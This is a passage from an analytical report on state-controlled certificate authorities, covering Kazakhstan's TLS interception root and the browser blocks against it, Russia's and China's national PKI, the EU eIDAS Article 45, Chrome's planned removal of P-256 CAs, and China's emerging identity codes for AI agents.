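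On 6 August President Tokayev said the interception had been a test carried out on his orders, according to RFE/RL's *Kazakhstan Halts Internet Surveillance Plan That Sidestepped Encryption On Phones*. It stopped the next day. Google and Mozilla blocked the root certificate two weeks later, on 21 August, and The Next Web's *Google, Apple, and Mozilla won't budge on Kazakhstan's sneaky plot to spy* (2019) reported that Apple was taking similar steps for Safari.

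### How the interception worked

Suppose someone in the capital installs the root and then opens Facebook.

1. The root joins the trust anchors on that person's device. Nothing limits the names it can certify.
2. The browser starts a connection to Facebook. Its first message contains the site's name in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), because one server may host many sites.
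3. Equipment on the provider's network reads the name. If the name is on the target list, the equipment answers in Facebook's place and opens its own connection to the real Facebook.
4. The equipment copies the names from Facebook's real certificate into a new certificate, puts in a public key of its own, and signs the result with a key that chains up to the Qaznet root. The new file is an interception certificate.
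5. The browser checks the chain. Every check passes, and the browser shows its usual padlock.
6. The user types a password. The equipment decrypts it, can read or change it, and encrypts it again for Facebook.

If the user hasn't installed the root, the process fails at step 5 with a warning. Most of the targeted sites used a setting called Strict Transport Security, which stops people from clicking past such warnings. Anyone on an affected route who ignored the government's instruction therefore lost access to those sites.

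Transparency logs didn't prevent this kind of interception because Chrome's logging rule didn't cover user-added roots. Firefox had a built-in list of the keys that certain important sites should use, but by default a user-added root overrode it.

### An exception to the browsers' own rule

Browser makers normally let users add their own certificate authorities. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) gives two reasons: developers need to inspect their own connections, and companies monitor traffic on their internal networks. Many antivirus programs also rely on added roots. The browser treats an added root as the user's deliberate choice, so blocking the Qaznet root meant overruling people who had, at least formally, chosen to trust it.

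Mozilla was at first reluctant to block the certificate. On 18 July 2019 Wayne Thayer, who worked on its root programme, summed up the earlier forum discussion as leaning against a block. Several participants had expected the government to respond to one by distributing its own version of a browser. Matthew Hardeman thought such a version would rarely get security updates, leaving people with no privacy and with computers that were easier to break into. Peter Gutmann warned that users might fall back on unencrypted connections. Eric Mill pointed out that Mozilla had only ever acted against certificates that browsers trusted by default, and thought this was a sensible limit.

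Kazakh users argued the other way on Mozilla's bug tracker. One predicted that most people, especially older people, would ignore a mere warning. Others expected Russia, Iran or Belarus to copy the scheme if it worked.

Mozilla's *Protecting our Users in Kazakhstan* justified the exception on the grounds that people there had no "meaningful choice" about installing the root. Google said the mechanism for adding roots was not appropriate for intercepting traffic on the public internet. Mozilla's consent argument is reasonable but imperfect, since an employee may not have much choice about a company's root either. But the employee can do private business on another device at home, whereas Kazakhstan's instruction covered every device a person owned.

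One critic on the tracker compared the state's equipment to the commercial services that decrypt traffic for many large websites. Tom Ritter replied that those websites had agreed to share their data with the service. Facebook had no such agreement with the Kazakh government.

### What the Michigan team measured

Sundara Raman and three of the co-authors worked at the universities of Michigan and Colorado, so they needed a way to study the system from abroad. They also wanted to avoid putting Kazakh volunteers at legal risk. They found that the equipment reacted to connections in either direction, so a computer in North America could test for interception by contacting a web server in Kazakhstan unrelated to Facebook and writing "facebook.com" in the SNI field. If the route passed through the equipment, it returned a certificate signed under the Qaznet root.

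This worked only with servers that held a valid certificate of their own, which left 6,736 out of more than 200,000. On 22 July the researchers triggered interception on connections from North America to 459 of them (7%). From a rented machine inside Kazakhstan, they triggered it on connections to 1,598 (24%). To locate the equipment, they sent messages that could travel only a set number of steps through the network, and raised that limit until the false certificate appeared. The routes all passed through Kazakhtelecom, and nearly always through the same few machines there.

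The team then tested the world's 10,000 most popular domains. Only 37 triggered interception: 20 belonging to Google, seven to Facebook, seven to the Russian company Mail.ru, and three others, including Twitter. Most were for email, messaging or social media. Tests every ten minutes showed the system shut down on 26 July and came back four days later with changed settings, which suggests engineers were still adjusting it.

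The 7% and 24% figures are shares of servers on particular routes, so they don't measure the share of Kazakhstan's population affected. The team also couldn't tell how many people had installed the root. It asked some of the targeted companies for data, but none would share any. The tests used lists of globally popular and globally censored sites, so they might have missed small Kazakh opposition sites. The researchers saw no sign that the equipment altered pages, but they couldn't rule it out, and they couldn't see what the state did with anything it decrypted.

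### The government's reasons

Officials said the root certificate would protect people from "hacker attacks, online fraud and other kinds of cyber threats", according to AKIpress' *Kazakhstan halts introduction of internet surveillance system* (2019). After the halt, the security committee said the trial had exposed thousands of attacks and spying attempts, as OCCRP's *Kazakh Officials Delay Suspicious Internet Security Requirement* (2019) reported. The committee reserved the right to use the certificate again if national security were threatened.

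In 2020 Ramil Bektemirov, of the state's technical agency, made a better argument, that about 70% of traffic was encrypted and the state couldn't find and block prohibited content without looking inside it. This is partly true. A provider can't see which page of an encrypted site someone is reading, so it has to block the whole site or none of it. For example, a Kazakh court objected to certain Vice News pages about the Islamic State, and providers have blocked all of Vice News since 2015. Some people who had installed the root certificate in 2019 reported that only certain Facebook pages were blocked, which fits Bektemirov's account.

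The target list included email and private messaging, which are odd places to look for banned publications, and Sundara Raman and colleagues concluded that surveillance was the more likely motive. The system also made people more vulnerable to attackers other than the government. Until 19 July its certificates used 1,024-bit keys, which the researchers thought many states could break. Providers sent customers to an unencrypted web page to download the root certificate, so anyone able to tamper with that page could have substituted their own. Lawyers called the scheme illegal, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan halts introduction of internet surveillance system* (2019), and several said in the week of the halt that they had sued.

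### New roots after 2020

In December 2020, during an official cybersecurity exercise, providers again told customers to install a state root to keep access to foreign sites. The root was new, so the 2019 block didn't cover it. This time Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all announced a block the same month (Erwin and Wilson, 2020, *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan*).

The government then began replacing its roots. Firefox's blocklist identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so each replacement needed a new entry. Mozilla (2021) added a regenerated root to the list in January, and *Add another regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL* (Wilson, 2021) requested another entry in June. Mozilla's own numbering had reached ten by the time it dealt with theuser's report, *Add New Kazakhstan Root Certificate to OneCRL*, in February 2024. In September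 2024, *add another Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL (September 2024)* (keeler, 2024) requested another entry because the root appeared to have been regenerated again.

These blocks depend on somebody noticing the new root. In September 2024 a volunteer checked the government's download page and found a root posted about seven and a half hours earlier. The volunteer had looked only because a new report on Kazakh censorship came out that day.

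That report, *Kazakhstan*, used measurements from volunteers who run a censorship-testing app. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) produced it with two groups that study internet freedom in the region. Data from 2021 to 2024 included interception certificates for 14 domains, issued through seven intermediates under four roots. One intermediate came from the root that the volunteer had just found. That intermediate's start date was four weeks earlier, so the state may have been using the root for some time before Firefox blocked it.

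The later interception looks different from that of 2019. The 14 domains include none of the 37 earlier targets. They are mostly Russian and Central Asian news sites, plus Pinterest and a file-sharing site. OONI also found the interception much more widely, and reported the same certificate at 19 providers. Its list has 19 networks, but three companies appear twice, so 16 companies is more accurate. OONI took this as a sign of close coordination between providers, but central equipment at Kazakhtelecom could produce much the same pattern, as it did in 2019, when traffic to other companies' networks also passed through it.

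The state also let its certificates expire. OONI found no valid intermediate certificate in its data from November 2021 to August 2023, yet the interception equipment kept presenting an expired one. Even users who had installed the root certificate would have received an error, so for those 21 months the system could block sites but could hardly read anyone's traffic. OONI did not know the reason but suggested a misconfiguration or forgotten renewals.

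### Why did the state lose?

In 2015 Kazakhstan's plan lapsed before any browser maker had acted, and in 2019 the interception ended two weeks before browsers blocked the certificate. These dates don't support the simplest version of the usual explanation, that Kazakhstan controlled the network but not the browser. The government may have expected the 2019 block, since the discussion at Mozilla was public from the second day, but there's no direct evidence that it did.

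Other explanations fit the August 2019 retreat better. Some evidence supports the president's claim that the system was a test, since the government had called it a pilot, the text messages went mainly to people in the capital, and the system's settings kept changing. Lawsuits preceded the retreats in both 2015 and 2019, and bad publicity probably mattered too. In Mauritius, by comparison, a similar plan ended before browser makers had to block anything. The country's communications regulator proposed in April 2021 to route social media traffic through a state-run proxy that would decrypt and archive it, which would have required users to install a certificate. Mozilla, Google and many civil society groups objected during the public consultation, and the proposal went no further.

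Low installation rates may also have contributed, although nobody has published a figure. This explanation still depends on the browser makers, because the government had to ask people to install a root only because browsers didn't include it. Phone apps were a further obstacle. Apps built for Android 7 or later ignore roots added by the user unless the developer chooses to trust them, so many people who followed the instruction would still have found that their apps didn't work.

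Control of the browser better explains why interception never became routine. The government said it would use the system again and tried to in 2020. Once all four companies had blocked the new root, the government could either let people reach Google and Facebook privately or make those sites unusable in the main browsers. It could have ordered people to use a browser of its own, as participants in the forum had feared, but apparently it didn't think this was worth the trouble. It could still block sites, and OONI found that it blocked dozens.

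### If a state can choose the software that agents run on

Kazakhstan needed millions of people to install its root certificate on their own devices, and foreign companies wrote the software on those devices. A state that wanted its root in AI agents might face neither obstacle. On a company's servers, one engineer can set the list of trust anchors for thousands of agents. A government could require domestic cloud providers and agent vendors to install the root as a condition of their licences, and inspect them for compliance. It could also approve only agent software that accepts the root, which is easier to arrange when the code is open source. Russia already has a national root and a domestic browser that accepts it.

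The emergency block that browsers used in 2019 and 2020 would then be unavailable, because much server software can't receive one, as the eMudhra case showed. Even where a foreign developer could send out a block, the state's approved version of the software could omit it.

A compulsory root would let the shipping company's own government pose as the foreign port and read the company's bookings or change the account number on an invoice. The government couldn't use the same root to pose as the company's agent to the real port, because the port has its own list of trusted roots.

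The risk from interception also depends on how the agent proves its identity. If it sends a bearer token, the interceptor can copy and use it. If the agent signs each request with its own key, the interceptor can read and forward the request but can't change the signed parts unnoticed. TLS also lets the agent sign the connection's opening exchange with its key, which gives the best protection. An intercepted agent would be signing its exchange with the interceptor, so the port would reject the signature. Interception would then break the connection, and the government would have to choose between leaving the traffic alone and losing the trade.

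That protection assumes the state controls only the list of anchors. A government that can dictate the rest of the software doesn't need false certificates, since it can require the agent to send it a copy of every message or hand over its private key. The port would see a valid credential and a normal connection. It could refuse to deal with agents that run the mandated software, but it would need some evidence of which software an agent runs. One port's refusal would also have little effect. The four browser makers had leverage because Kazakh users depended on their products, but companies in a bloc with its own agent software may not depend on anyone outside it.

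A state may also have a good reason to want its root accepted, such as letting agents reach the tax office or customs. In Kazakhstan, theuser claimed, many people install state certificates because some government sites require them. In the 2016 forum discussion, Jakob Bohm suggested as a compromise that browsers accept the Kazakh root for government addresses under gov.kz and reject it for everything else. Wouters objected that users wouldn't have agreed even to that. For agents, a limited root would still be much better than an unlimited one, because the government could intercept traffic to its own sites, which it can read anyway, but not traffic to a foreign port. The developer would have to put the limit in the agent software, since a government that wants to intercept foreign traffic won't write such a limit into its own root. But if the same government decides which software is legal,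 it can have the limit removed.

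## National certificate authorities, legal recognition and national cryptography

Kazakhstan's government never got its root certificate into lasting use. Russia bypassed foreign browser makers by relying on domestic ones. The European Union passed a law that requires browser makers to recognise certificates from issuers its member states supervise. China runs a separate certificate system that uses its own algorithms, and most foreign software can't check its certificates.

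### Russia's state root

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most Russian websites used certificates from foreign CAs. The United States, the EU and others imposed sanctions on Russian banks and state bodies, and some CAs, including DigiCert and Sectigo, two of the largest commercial ones, stopped issuing certificates for Russian domains. Issuers also revoked certificates that some sanctioned banks already held. The banks still controlled their domain names and private keys, but their customers could now see a security warning instead of the login page.

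In March 2022 Russia's digital ministry created its own root certificate, Russian Trusted Root CA, which is valid until 2032. It offered free certificates to Russian organisations through Gosuslugi, the state services portal. Yandex Browser and Atom, a browser from the Russian company VK, accept the root by default. Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge don't, so their users see a warning on sites with state certificates unless they install the root by following the instructions on Gosuslugi. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, moved its websites to state certificates in autumn 2022 and told customers to install the root or switch to a Russian browser.

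The state root has spread mainly among organisations under sanctions or at risk of them, such as banks and government bodies. *Where .ru?*, a 2022 study of Russian domains by Jonker, Akiwate and colleagues, found that Let's Encrypt issued nearly all new certificates for those domains after the sanctions, while the state authority had issued very few. Let's Encrypt, an American non-profit that issues free certificates automatically, was still the usual choice for ordinary Russian sites in 2025. Usage in 2026 is harder to measure because certificates under the state root usually don't appear in the public logs that researchers use to count other certificates.

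Russia's experience confirms that foreign issuers may cut off customers for political reasons, but not all of them did. Browsers accept many issuers, so a Russian shop that lost its commercial certificate could get a free one from Let's Encrypt within minutes. This protection is weaker than it looks because one American organisation now serves most of the country's sites, and a change in US sanctions could force it to stop.

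The other fear is that Russia will use the root to intercept traffic, as Kazakhstan did with its own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned about this as soon as the root appeared. Nobody has publicly produced an interception certificate signed under it, although an operation against a few people might never be discovered. Yandex said its browser would accept state certificates only for domains on a published list, so it would reject one for Gmail. But that limit is in the browser, and Yandex has to obey Russian law. The limit also doesn't protect anyone who installs the root in Windows, because Chrome will then accept certificates signed under it for any domain.

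Foreign issuers' refusal to serve Russian customers made the interception risk worse. Few Russians had a reason to install a state root before 2022, but afterwards they needed it to reach their bank without a warning. A foreign government that orders its issuers to drop Russian companies' agents would probably have the same effect, and would push those companies towards an issuer their own state controls. A foreign port that later receives the state-issued credential can't tell whether the shipping company preferred that issuer or had no alternative.

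### Article 45 and the browser makers

The EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, eIDAS, created the qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), which names the person or company behind a site as well as the domain. Only a qualified issuer can sign one. Qualified issuers have passed an audit, are supervised by a member state and appear on that state's trusted list. Browser makers gave QWACs no special treatment. A qualified issuer still had to apply to each root programme like any other CA, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing verified company names beside the address.

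In June 2021 the European Commission proposed to change this through Article 45 of a revised eIDAS. It argued that people should be able to see who runs a website before they hand over money or data, and that a certificate that met European law should work in browsers throughout Europe. Supporters also objected to four American companies deciding which European issuers to trust.

More than 500 scientists and researchers signed an open letter against the near-final text in November 2023. Mozilla and other internet companies published their own objections. Both groups feared that any of the 27 member states could approve an issuer, and that browsers would then have to accept its certificates for sites everywhere and couldn't remove it without a government's agreement. A ban on extra requirements might also have stopped browsers from requiring public logging. The DigiNotar breach supported their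 case, because the company was a supervised issuer of qualified certificates under Dutch law when the intruder got in.

Critics also doubted that showing company names would help. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name. Browsers at the time displayed the name as they would have for the well-known payments firm. Google's research had also found that people barely noticed such labels.

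The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, kept the duty but gave browser makers more room:

- Providers of browsers must recognise qualified certificates and display the identity data in them in a user-friendly way. Small companies are exempt during their first five years of offering a browser.
- Nobody may impose mandatory requirements on these certificates beyond those in the regulation.
- A browser maker may take precautionary measures against a certificate or set of certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. It must notify the Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's holder. The supervisory body then investigates, and can ask the browser maker to end the measures if it leaves the certificate's qualified status in place.
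- A recital, which guides interpretation but isn't itself a rule, preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure domain names and encrypt traffic.

If courts and regulators follow the recital, it resolves much of the scientists' objection. When the law passed, the Commission also declared that the duty served only to display the site owner's identity. But the ban on extra requirements is in the binding text. A browser maker that wanted to drop a qualified issuer for the reasons Mozilla gave against DarkMatter would have trouble calling its suspicions about the owner a "breach of security".

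European standards let a site avoid that conflict by using two certificates. The site sets up its encrypted connection with an ordinary certificate from a CA in the browser's root store. It then supplies a separate QWAC and a statement, signed with the QWAC's key, linking the two certificates. The browser checks the QWAC against the EU's lists and shows the owner's name. If a state-supervised issuer lies here, the browser may display the wrong company, but the issuer can't use the QWAC to intercept the connection. The standards also permit a single certificate for both purposes, but its issuer must satisfy both the EU and the browser maker.

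The revised regulation entered into force in May 2024 but left the technical standards to later Commission acts, so browser support is only becoming a practical matter in 2026. Google has added the two-certificate method to Chrome's code. Disagreements between a browser maker and a supervisory body about a particular issuer will raise harder questions.

The objection that people ignore company names is weaker for agents, because software can compare a company's registration number with the one in a contract every time. The Kentucky company's number would not match. European banks already rely on this kind of check. Under EU payment rules, a firm that wants access to a customer's account can present a QWAC that names the firm and lists the payment services its regulator has authorised. But Article 45 doesn't apply to a port that checks agents' credentials, because the duty falls on providers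 of web browsers.

### China's two certificates

China's national algorithms include SM2 for signatures and public-key encryption, SM3 for hashing (reducing a message to a short fingerprint) and SM4 for encrypting data with a shared key. SM2 uses an elliptic curve, like the keys in the eMudhra case, but China chose its own curve. States have some reason to prefer algorithms they designed themselves. Cryptographers concluded from documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a weakness in a random-number algorithm that NIST had published as a standard. NIST withdrew the algorithm in 2014.

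The Chinese system gives each organisation or device two certificates, one for signing and one for encryption. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ACME Extension for SM2 Dual-Certificate System*, propose a way to automate issuance. Three of the four authors work at Huawei and the fourth at TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate company. Their draft describes the process as follows:

1. The client generates a signing key pair and keeps the private key. The rules forbid the issuer's server from generating it on the client's behalf.
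2. The CA checks that the client controls the name it asks for and issues the signing certificate.
3. The client requests the encryption certificate and signs a fresh random token with its signing key. This authorises a key management centre to act for it.
4. The centre, not the client, generates the encryption key pair. It keeps the means to recover the private key, an arrangement called key escrow.
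5. The centre encrypts the new private key with SM4, encrypts the SM4 key with the client's public signing key, and sends both. The client opens this "digital envelope" with its private signing key.

Geng and colleagues note that Chinese rules require escrow so that encryption keys can be recovered and audited. They say their draft accommodates those rules but does not recommend escrow, and they limit its scope to systems that follow Chinese standards. The draft does not apply to public web certificates, whose issuance protocol is designed for private keys that never leave the client's control.

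Escrow damages secrecy much more than it helps impersonation. In the simpler mode of TLCP, China's national counterpart to TLS, the client picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's public encryption key, and both sides derive their session keys from it. An agency that records the traffic and later obtains the matching private key from escrow can decrypt all of it. The agency needs no false certificate, so neither the server nor the client notices. It can't pose as the server with that key alone, because the server must also sign random values from each new connection with its signing key.

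China's algorithms can also run in TLS 1.3, the current version of the international protocol, where both sides generate temporary keys for each connection and use the long-term key only to sign. In that case, an escrowed encryption key cannot decrypt recorded traffic. Someone assessing a Chinese counterpart would therefore need to know how its software sets up connections as well as which certificate it holds.

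A state that directs both the key centre and the CA can also impersonate someone by generating a new signing key, having the CA certify it under the victim's name, and signing with it. Keeping the original signing key on the client's own machine doesn't prevent this, although the false certificate would be evidence if anyone outside found it. Separating signing keys from escrowed keys would also matter for China's identity codes for agents. If an agent's signing key stays with its operator, holding a different key in escrow doesn't let the state sign the agent's orders.

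In a second draft, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ACME STAR Extension for SM2 Dual-Certificate Automated Key Rotation*, try to limit the damage from a leaked encryption key. They acknowledge that a leak exposes data encrypted in the past and that revoking the certificate afterwards can't undo this. Their answer is a fresh key pair at each renewal, which also saves the centre from storing millions of keys separately. The centre holds a secret number s and publishes S = sG, where G is a fixed point on the SM2 curve. For renewal period i it derives another secret number rᵢ and computes

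private key = s + rᵢ (mod q), public key = S + rᵢG,

where q is the number of points in the group that G generates. The two match because (s + rᵢ)G = sG + rᵢG. A thief who steals one period's private key can't work out the others without the centre's secrets. But anybody who has that key and also learns rᵢ can subtract to find s, so the separation between periods depends on keeping the rᵢ values secret.

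The change protects customers from outside thieves but not from the centre, which can still recover the key for any period. The draft adds public cryptographic commitments so that auditors can check how each encryption certificate relates to the signing certificate that authorised it. It calls this approach "escrow auditable" rather than "escrow trusted". Such an audit can expose a key issued without authority, but it can't show whether someone with a copy of the centre's secrets recomputed an old key and read recorded traffic.

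### When the software can't check the signature

Most western browsers can't verify an SM2 certificate chain, even if they trust the issuer, because they have no code for that signature algorithm. Several Chinese browsers support SM2, and many Chinese sites with a mixed audience keep both an international certificate and an SM2 pair, and choose which to use based on the visitor's browser. Russia also has national algorithms, known as GOST, but its state root uses the international RSA algorithm so that people can add the root to ordinary devices.

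A port and a shipping company could therefore agree on an issuer and still fail to connect. Suppose the two states sign a treaty recognising each other's company registers, but the shipping company's issuer signs only with SM2. The port's server would need SM2 code to verify the company's certificates. Adding it is easier than resolving distrust of a government, since free SM2 software exists, but a security team may hesitate to put unfamiliar foreign cryptography on a server that releases containers. The issuer could instead run a second certificate chain with an algorithm the port supports.

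### Chrome drops P-256 authorities

Members of a trust system can also split over algorithms they had agreed on for years. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting CA keys that use the ECDSA signature algorithm on the P-256 elliptic curve. Visitors to a site whose certificate chain includes such a key will get a full-page warning. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA*, the rule starts with Chrome 164 and covers roots, intermediates and cross-certificates. It does not cover the website's own key, though Google advises operators to change that too.

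Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, collected the CA certificates that Chrome trusts for websites and found 340 with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 owners in Google's programme. About 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on one of them. The intermediates that sign with elliptic curves divide like this:

| CA owner | Intermediates on P-256 | Intermediates on larger curves | Share of all unexpired web certificates that depend on its P-256 keys |
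|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 9 | 0 | 15.2% |
| Sectigo | 248 | 30 | 5.8% |
| SSL.com | 4 | 48 | 2.0% |
| Microsec | 30 | 1 | under 0.1% for these five together |
| Amazon Trust Services | 27 | 35 | |
| DigiCert | 11 | 53 | |
| OISTE | 5 | 1 | |
| iTrusChina | 3 | 0 | |

These figures aren't evidence that Google aimed the change at foreign authorities, since its own CA has by far the most certificates to replace. Hurst, who founded that CA, explains that it chose P-256 for speed. P-256 signatures are smaller and quicker to verify than P-384 signatures, and engineers expected a quantum computer to break both curves at about the same time, so the larger curve seemed to offer little extra protection. Let's Encrypt uses P-384 and isn't affected. The burden is still unequal, because iTrusChina, a Chinese CA, has no intermediate on a larger elliptic curve to fall back on and, unlike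 Google Trust Services, doesn't share an owner with Chrome.

Most website owners should notice nothing, because nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline and the CA can issue replacements from a different chain. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reported that Mozilla is also moving away from P-256 but has given no cut-off date, so Firefox and Chrome may treat the same certificate differently for a while. On 16 March, a site using one of these certificates could open normally in Firefox but produce a full-page warning in Chrome, although both browser makers still accept the CA as an organisation.

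EU law could complicate the change slightly. Microsec, a Hungarian company, is a qualified issuer under eIDAS, and 30 of its 31 elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256. If Google refuses those chains, it can probably rely on the recital about encryption technology. Its position would be less certain if it refused to display an identity from a separate QWAC only because the certificate used P-256.

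### The weaknesses nobody has named

Google's announcement came one day after the NSA told operators of sensitive US government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. American security agencies said, without naming the algorithms, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They linked their findings to the government's announcement of 2 December but did not name an algorithm or mention Chrome. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both are withholding their methods and plan to finish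 moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

P-256 may be one of the weakened algorithms. Google referred only to "increased urgency" and drew no connection to the AI companies. AsiaOne reported that the cryptographers Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda pointed to P-256 after reading the NSA's statement. Hurst had read the NSA's list of algorithms more cautiously than Valsorda, but thinks Chrome's rule supports Valsorda's view that the list was a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 had been broken, in the cryptographer's sense of being weaker than designed, but didn't know the details.

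Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, suggests a more mundane explanation, that Google may be following NSA guidance. The replacement certificates Google recommends meet an older NSA standard, which has never permitted P-256. Google acted a day after the warning and gave its own CA about three months, over the holidays, to move most of its certificates. That timing might be a coincidence, but a private hint seems at least as likely, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

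eMudhra's private keys were guessable only because they were so small, but a mathematical weakness in the curve could expose well-chosen keys too. An attacker could then sign certificates exactly as the CA does, and neither audits nor good management would prevent it. The damage would be greatest for roots, because they last for many years and their public keys are in every copy of the root store. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, explains the related difference between key agreement, which keeps traffic secret, and certificate signatures, which identify the server. Replacing key agreement protects new traffic from eavesdroppers, but attackers could still forge identities until the signatures change as well.

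How the discovery was disclosed also matters to rival states. Two American companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Keeping the details from attackers is sensible, but it means a Chinese or Russian CA with vulnerable keys has to guess from public hints which ones to replace. It might also wonder whether the NSA is using the weakness in the meantime. SM2 also uses a 256-bit curve, and nobody has publicly explained whether the discovery affects it. If it does, others besides the centre that holds China's escrowed keys could recover them.

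The move to post-quantum algorithms could divide the blocs further. The United States and its allies are adopting NIST's standards, while China opened its own call for new algorithms in 2025. Chrome plans to support a new compact format for post-quantum website certificates, and Google expects CAs to offer it very early in 2027. Agent software will need a similar change because many signed tokens now rely on P-256. A company that trades in both blocs may need one credential chain that uses NIST's algorithms and another that uses China's, even if the same registrar vouches for it in both.

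## China's identity codes for AI agents

China is also building a national identity system for AI agents. In May 2026 it published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven documents on how agents from different companies should identify, find and work with one another. The series introduces an agent identity code, a unique number that a registration body gives to each agent. The code is voluntary, but Chinese standards officials plan to make it compulsory.

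### The seven documents and their legal standing

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes what each part covers. Part 1 sets out the overall architecture, Part 2 defines the identity code, and Part 3 covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication. Parts 4 and 5 cover how agents publish descriptions of what they can do and search for suitable partners. Part 6 covers how agents exchange messages, in pairs or in groups, and Part 7 covers how they use outside tools.

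The architecture has five "domains", or areas of responsibility. When a shipping company's staff ask an agent to arrange a berth, the staff are in the user domain and the agent is in the agent domain. The management service domain provides identities and credentials. The interconnection service domain runs the directory of agents and passes messages between them. The resource access domain provides tools and data, such as a port's timetable.

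GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, the weakest kind of Chinese national standard. GB standards are mandatory, GB/T standards are recommended, and GB/Z documents offer guidance while an industry is still young. At a press conference on 26 June, national standards official Zhu Meina defended the choice of GB/Z, saying it leaves room for competing technical approaches and for trial and error, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*. The drafters had received more than 600 public comments, and over 50 companies were already running pilots.

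Zhu also announced that officials would turn the identity code documents into mandatory standards "when appropriate", but they have given no date. SESEC, the office that represents European standards bodies in China, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that officials first want to recruit pilot users and collect their feedback.

### The May policy on agents

China's Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission and industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. This was two weeks before the date that the catalogue entry *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) gives for the identity code document. The Science and Technology Daily journalist 马 reported in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that the policy calls for stronger implementation of the national standards on agent interconnection. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology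 policy, it also discusses registration platforms and digital identities for agents as parts of a future "Intelligent Internet".

A private developer probably has no legal duty to register an agent today, though commentators disagree about how binding the policy is. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for high-risk sectors such as healthcare, with self-regulation for low-risk ones. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, quoted in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, calls the policy a supporting document to the government's 2025 "AI Plus" initiative, aimed at public bodies, state-owned companies and large platforms. Wang's reading fits the Chinese title better, because the title uses the term "implementing opinions", a form that ministries use to set policy and direct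 officials. Ministries normally create binding duties for companies through formal rules or mandatory standards.

The policy could still matter well before any law requires agents to have a code. The Chinese state controls most of the country's large ports, and a state-owned port could ask visiting agents for one.

### One agent, from registration to revocation

Suppose the shipping company is in Shanghai and wants an identity for the agent that deals with ports. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology outlines a process like this:

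1. The company applies to an identity registration service provider, which verifies the agent.
2. If the agent passes, the provider creates an account for it.
3. The provider allocates an identity code, which belongs to that agent alone.
4. The provider issues a credential.
5. Before the agent works with another agent, each authenticates the other. What the agent may then do depends on its credential and the result of that check.
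6. The provider can later update the registration, suspend it, reactivate it or revoke it.

The code identifies an agent, but anyone who has seen the code can copy it. The credential therefore has to show that the agent presenting the code is entitled to use it, ideally by tying the code to a private key that only that agent controls.

The ministry doesn't explain what the provider verifies in step 1, which the port would need to know. The provider could check the company's registration, test the agent's software, or only confirm that someone has submitted a form.

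The ministry's account also doesn't specify which algorithms the credentials use or who generates the agent's private key. The operator would keep the signing key under the SM2 two-certificate system, but the ministry doesn't say whether agents will use that system.

### Who hands out the codes?

In its description, the ministry says registration service providers allocate the codes "centrally", but it doesn't say who licenses the providers, how many there will be, whether a company can choose between them, or how the authorities would remove a bad one. Root programmes answer these questions for the web in published rules, and the answers matter more to a foreign port than the format of the code.

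The state broadcaster CCTV reported in July that more than 2,000 codes had been issued to agents in key industries at a first ceremony in Beijing. The business news service Yicai (第一财经) carried the story as *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). That is enough codes for a pilot but not for general use. CCTV did not name the issuer or the recipients.

China may also end up with more than one official system. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, began trial operation of its own identity network for agents and invited companies to apply. The network has centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere, and offers registration, identity checks and a way to look up an agent's address, according to another Securities Times report, *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. The announcement doesn't explain how the network relates to GB/Z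 185, so it's unclear whether the network's identifiers will follow the national code or a Chinese agent might need both.

### The Beijing university design

Researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have published a more detailed design. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of Agent Collaboration Protocols and demonstrates them on a restaurant booking. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) submitted the architecture to the IETF in January as a draft titled *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. The January version was due to expire on 2 August.

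The draft closely resembles the national series. Both have an agent identity code and five domains, four of them with the same names, and in both, agents interact in pairs, in groups or in a mixture of the two. But the draft came out months earlier and does not cite the series, so it is only a guide to how the national system might work.

Under the draft, a code may contain:

- the registration centre that issued it
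- the company that provides the agent
- a serial number for the agent, and another for the running instance
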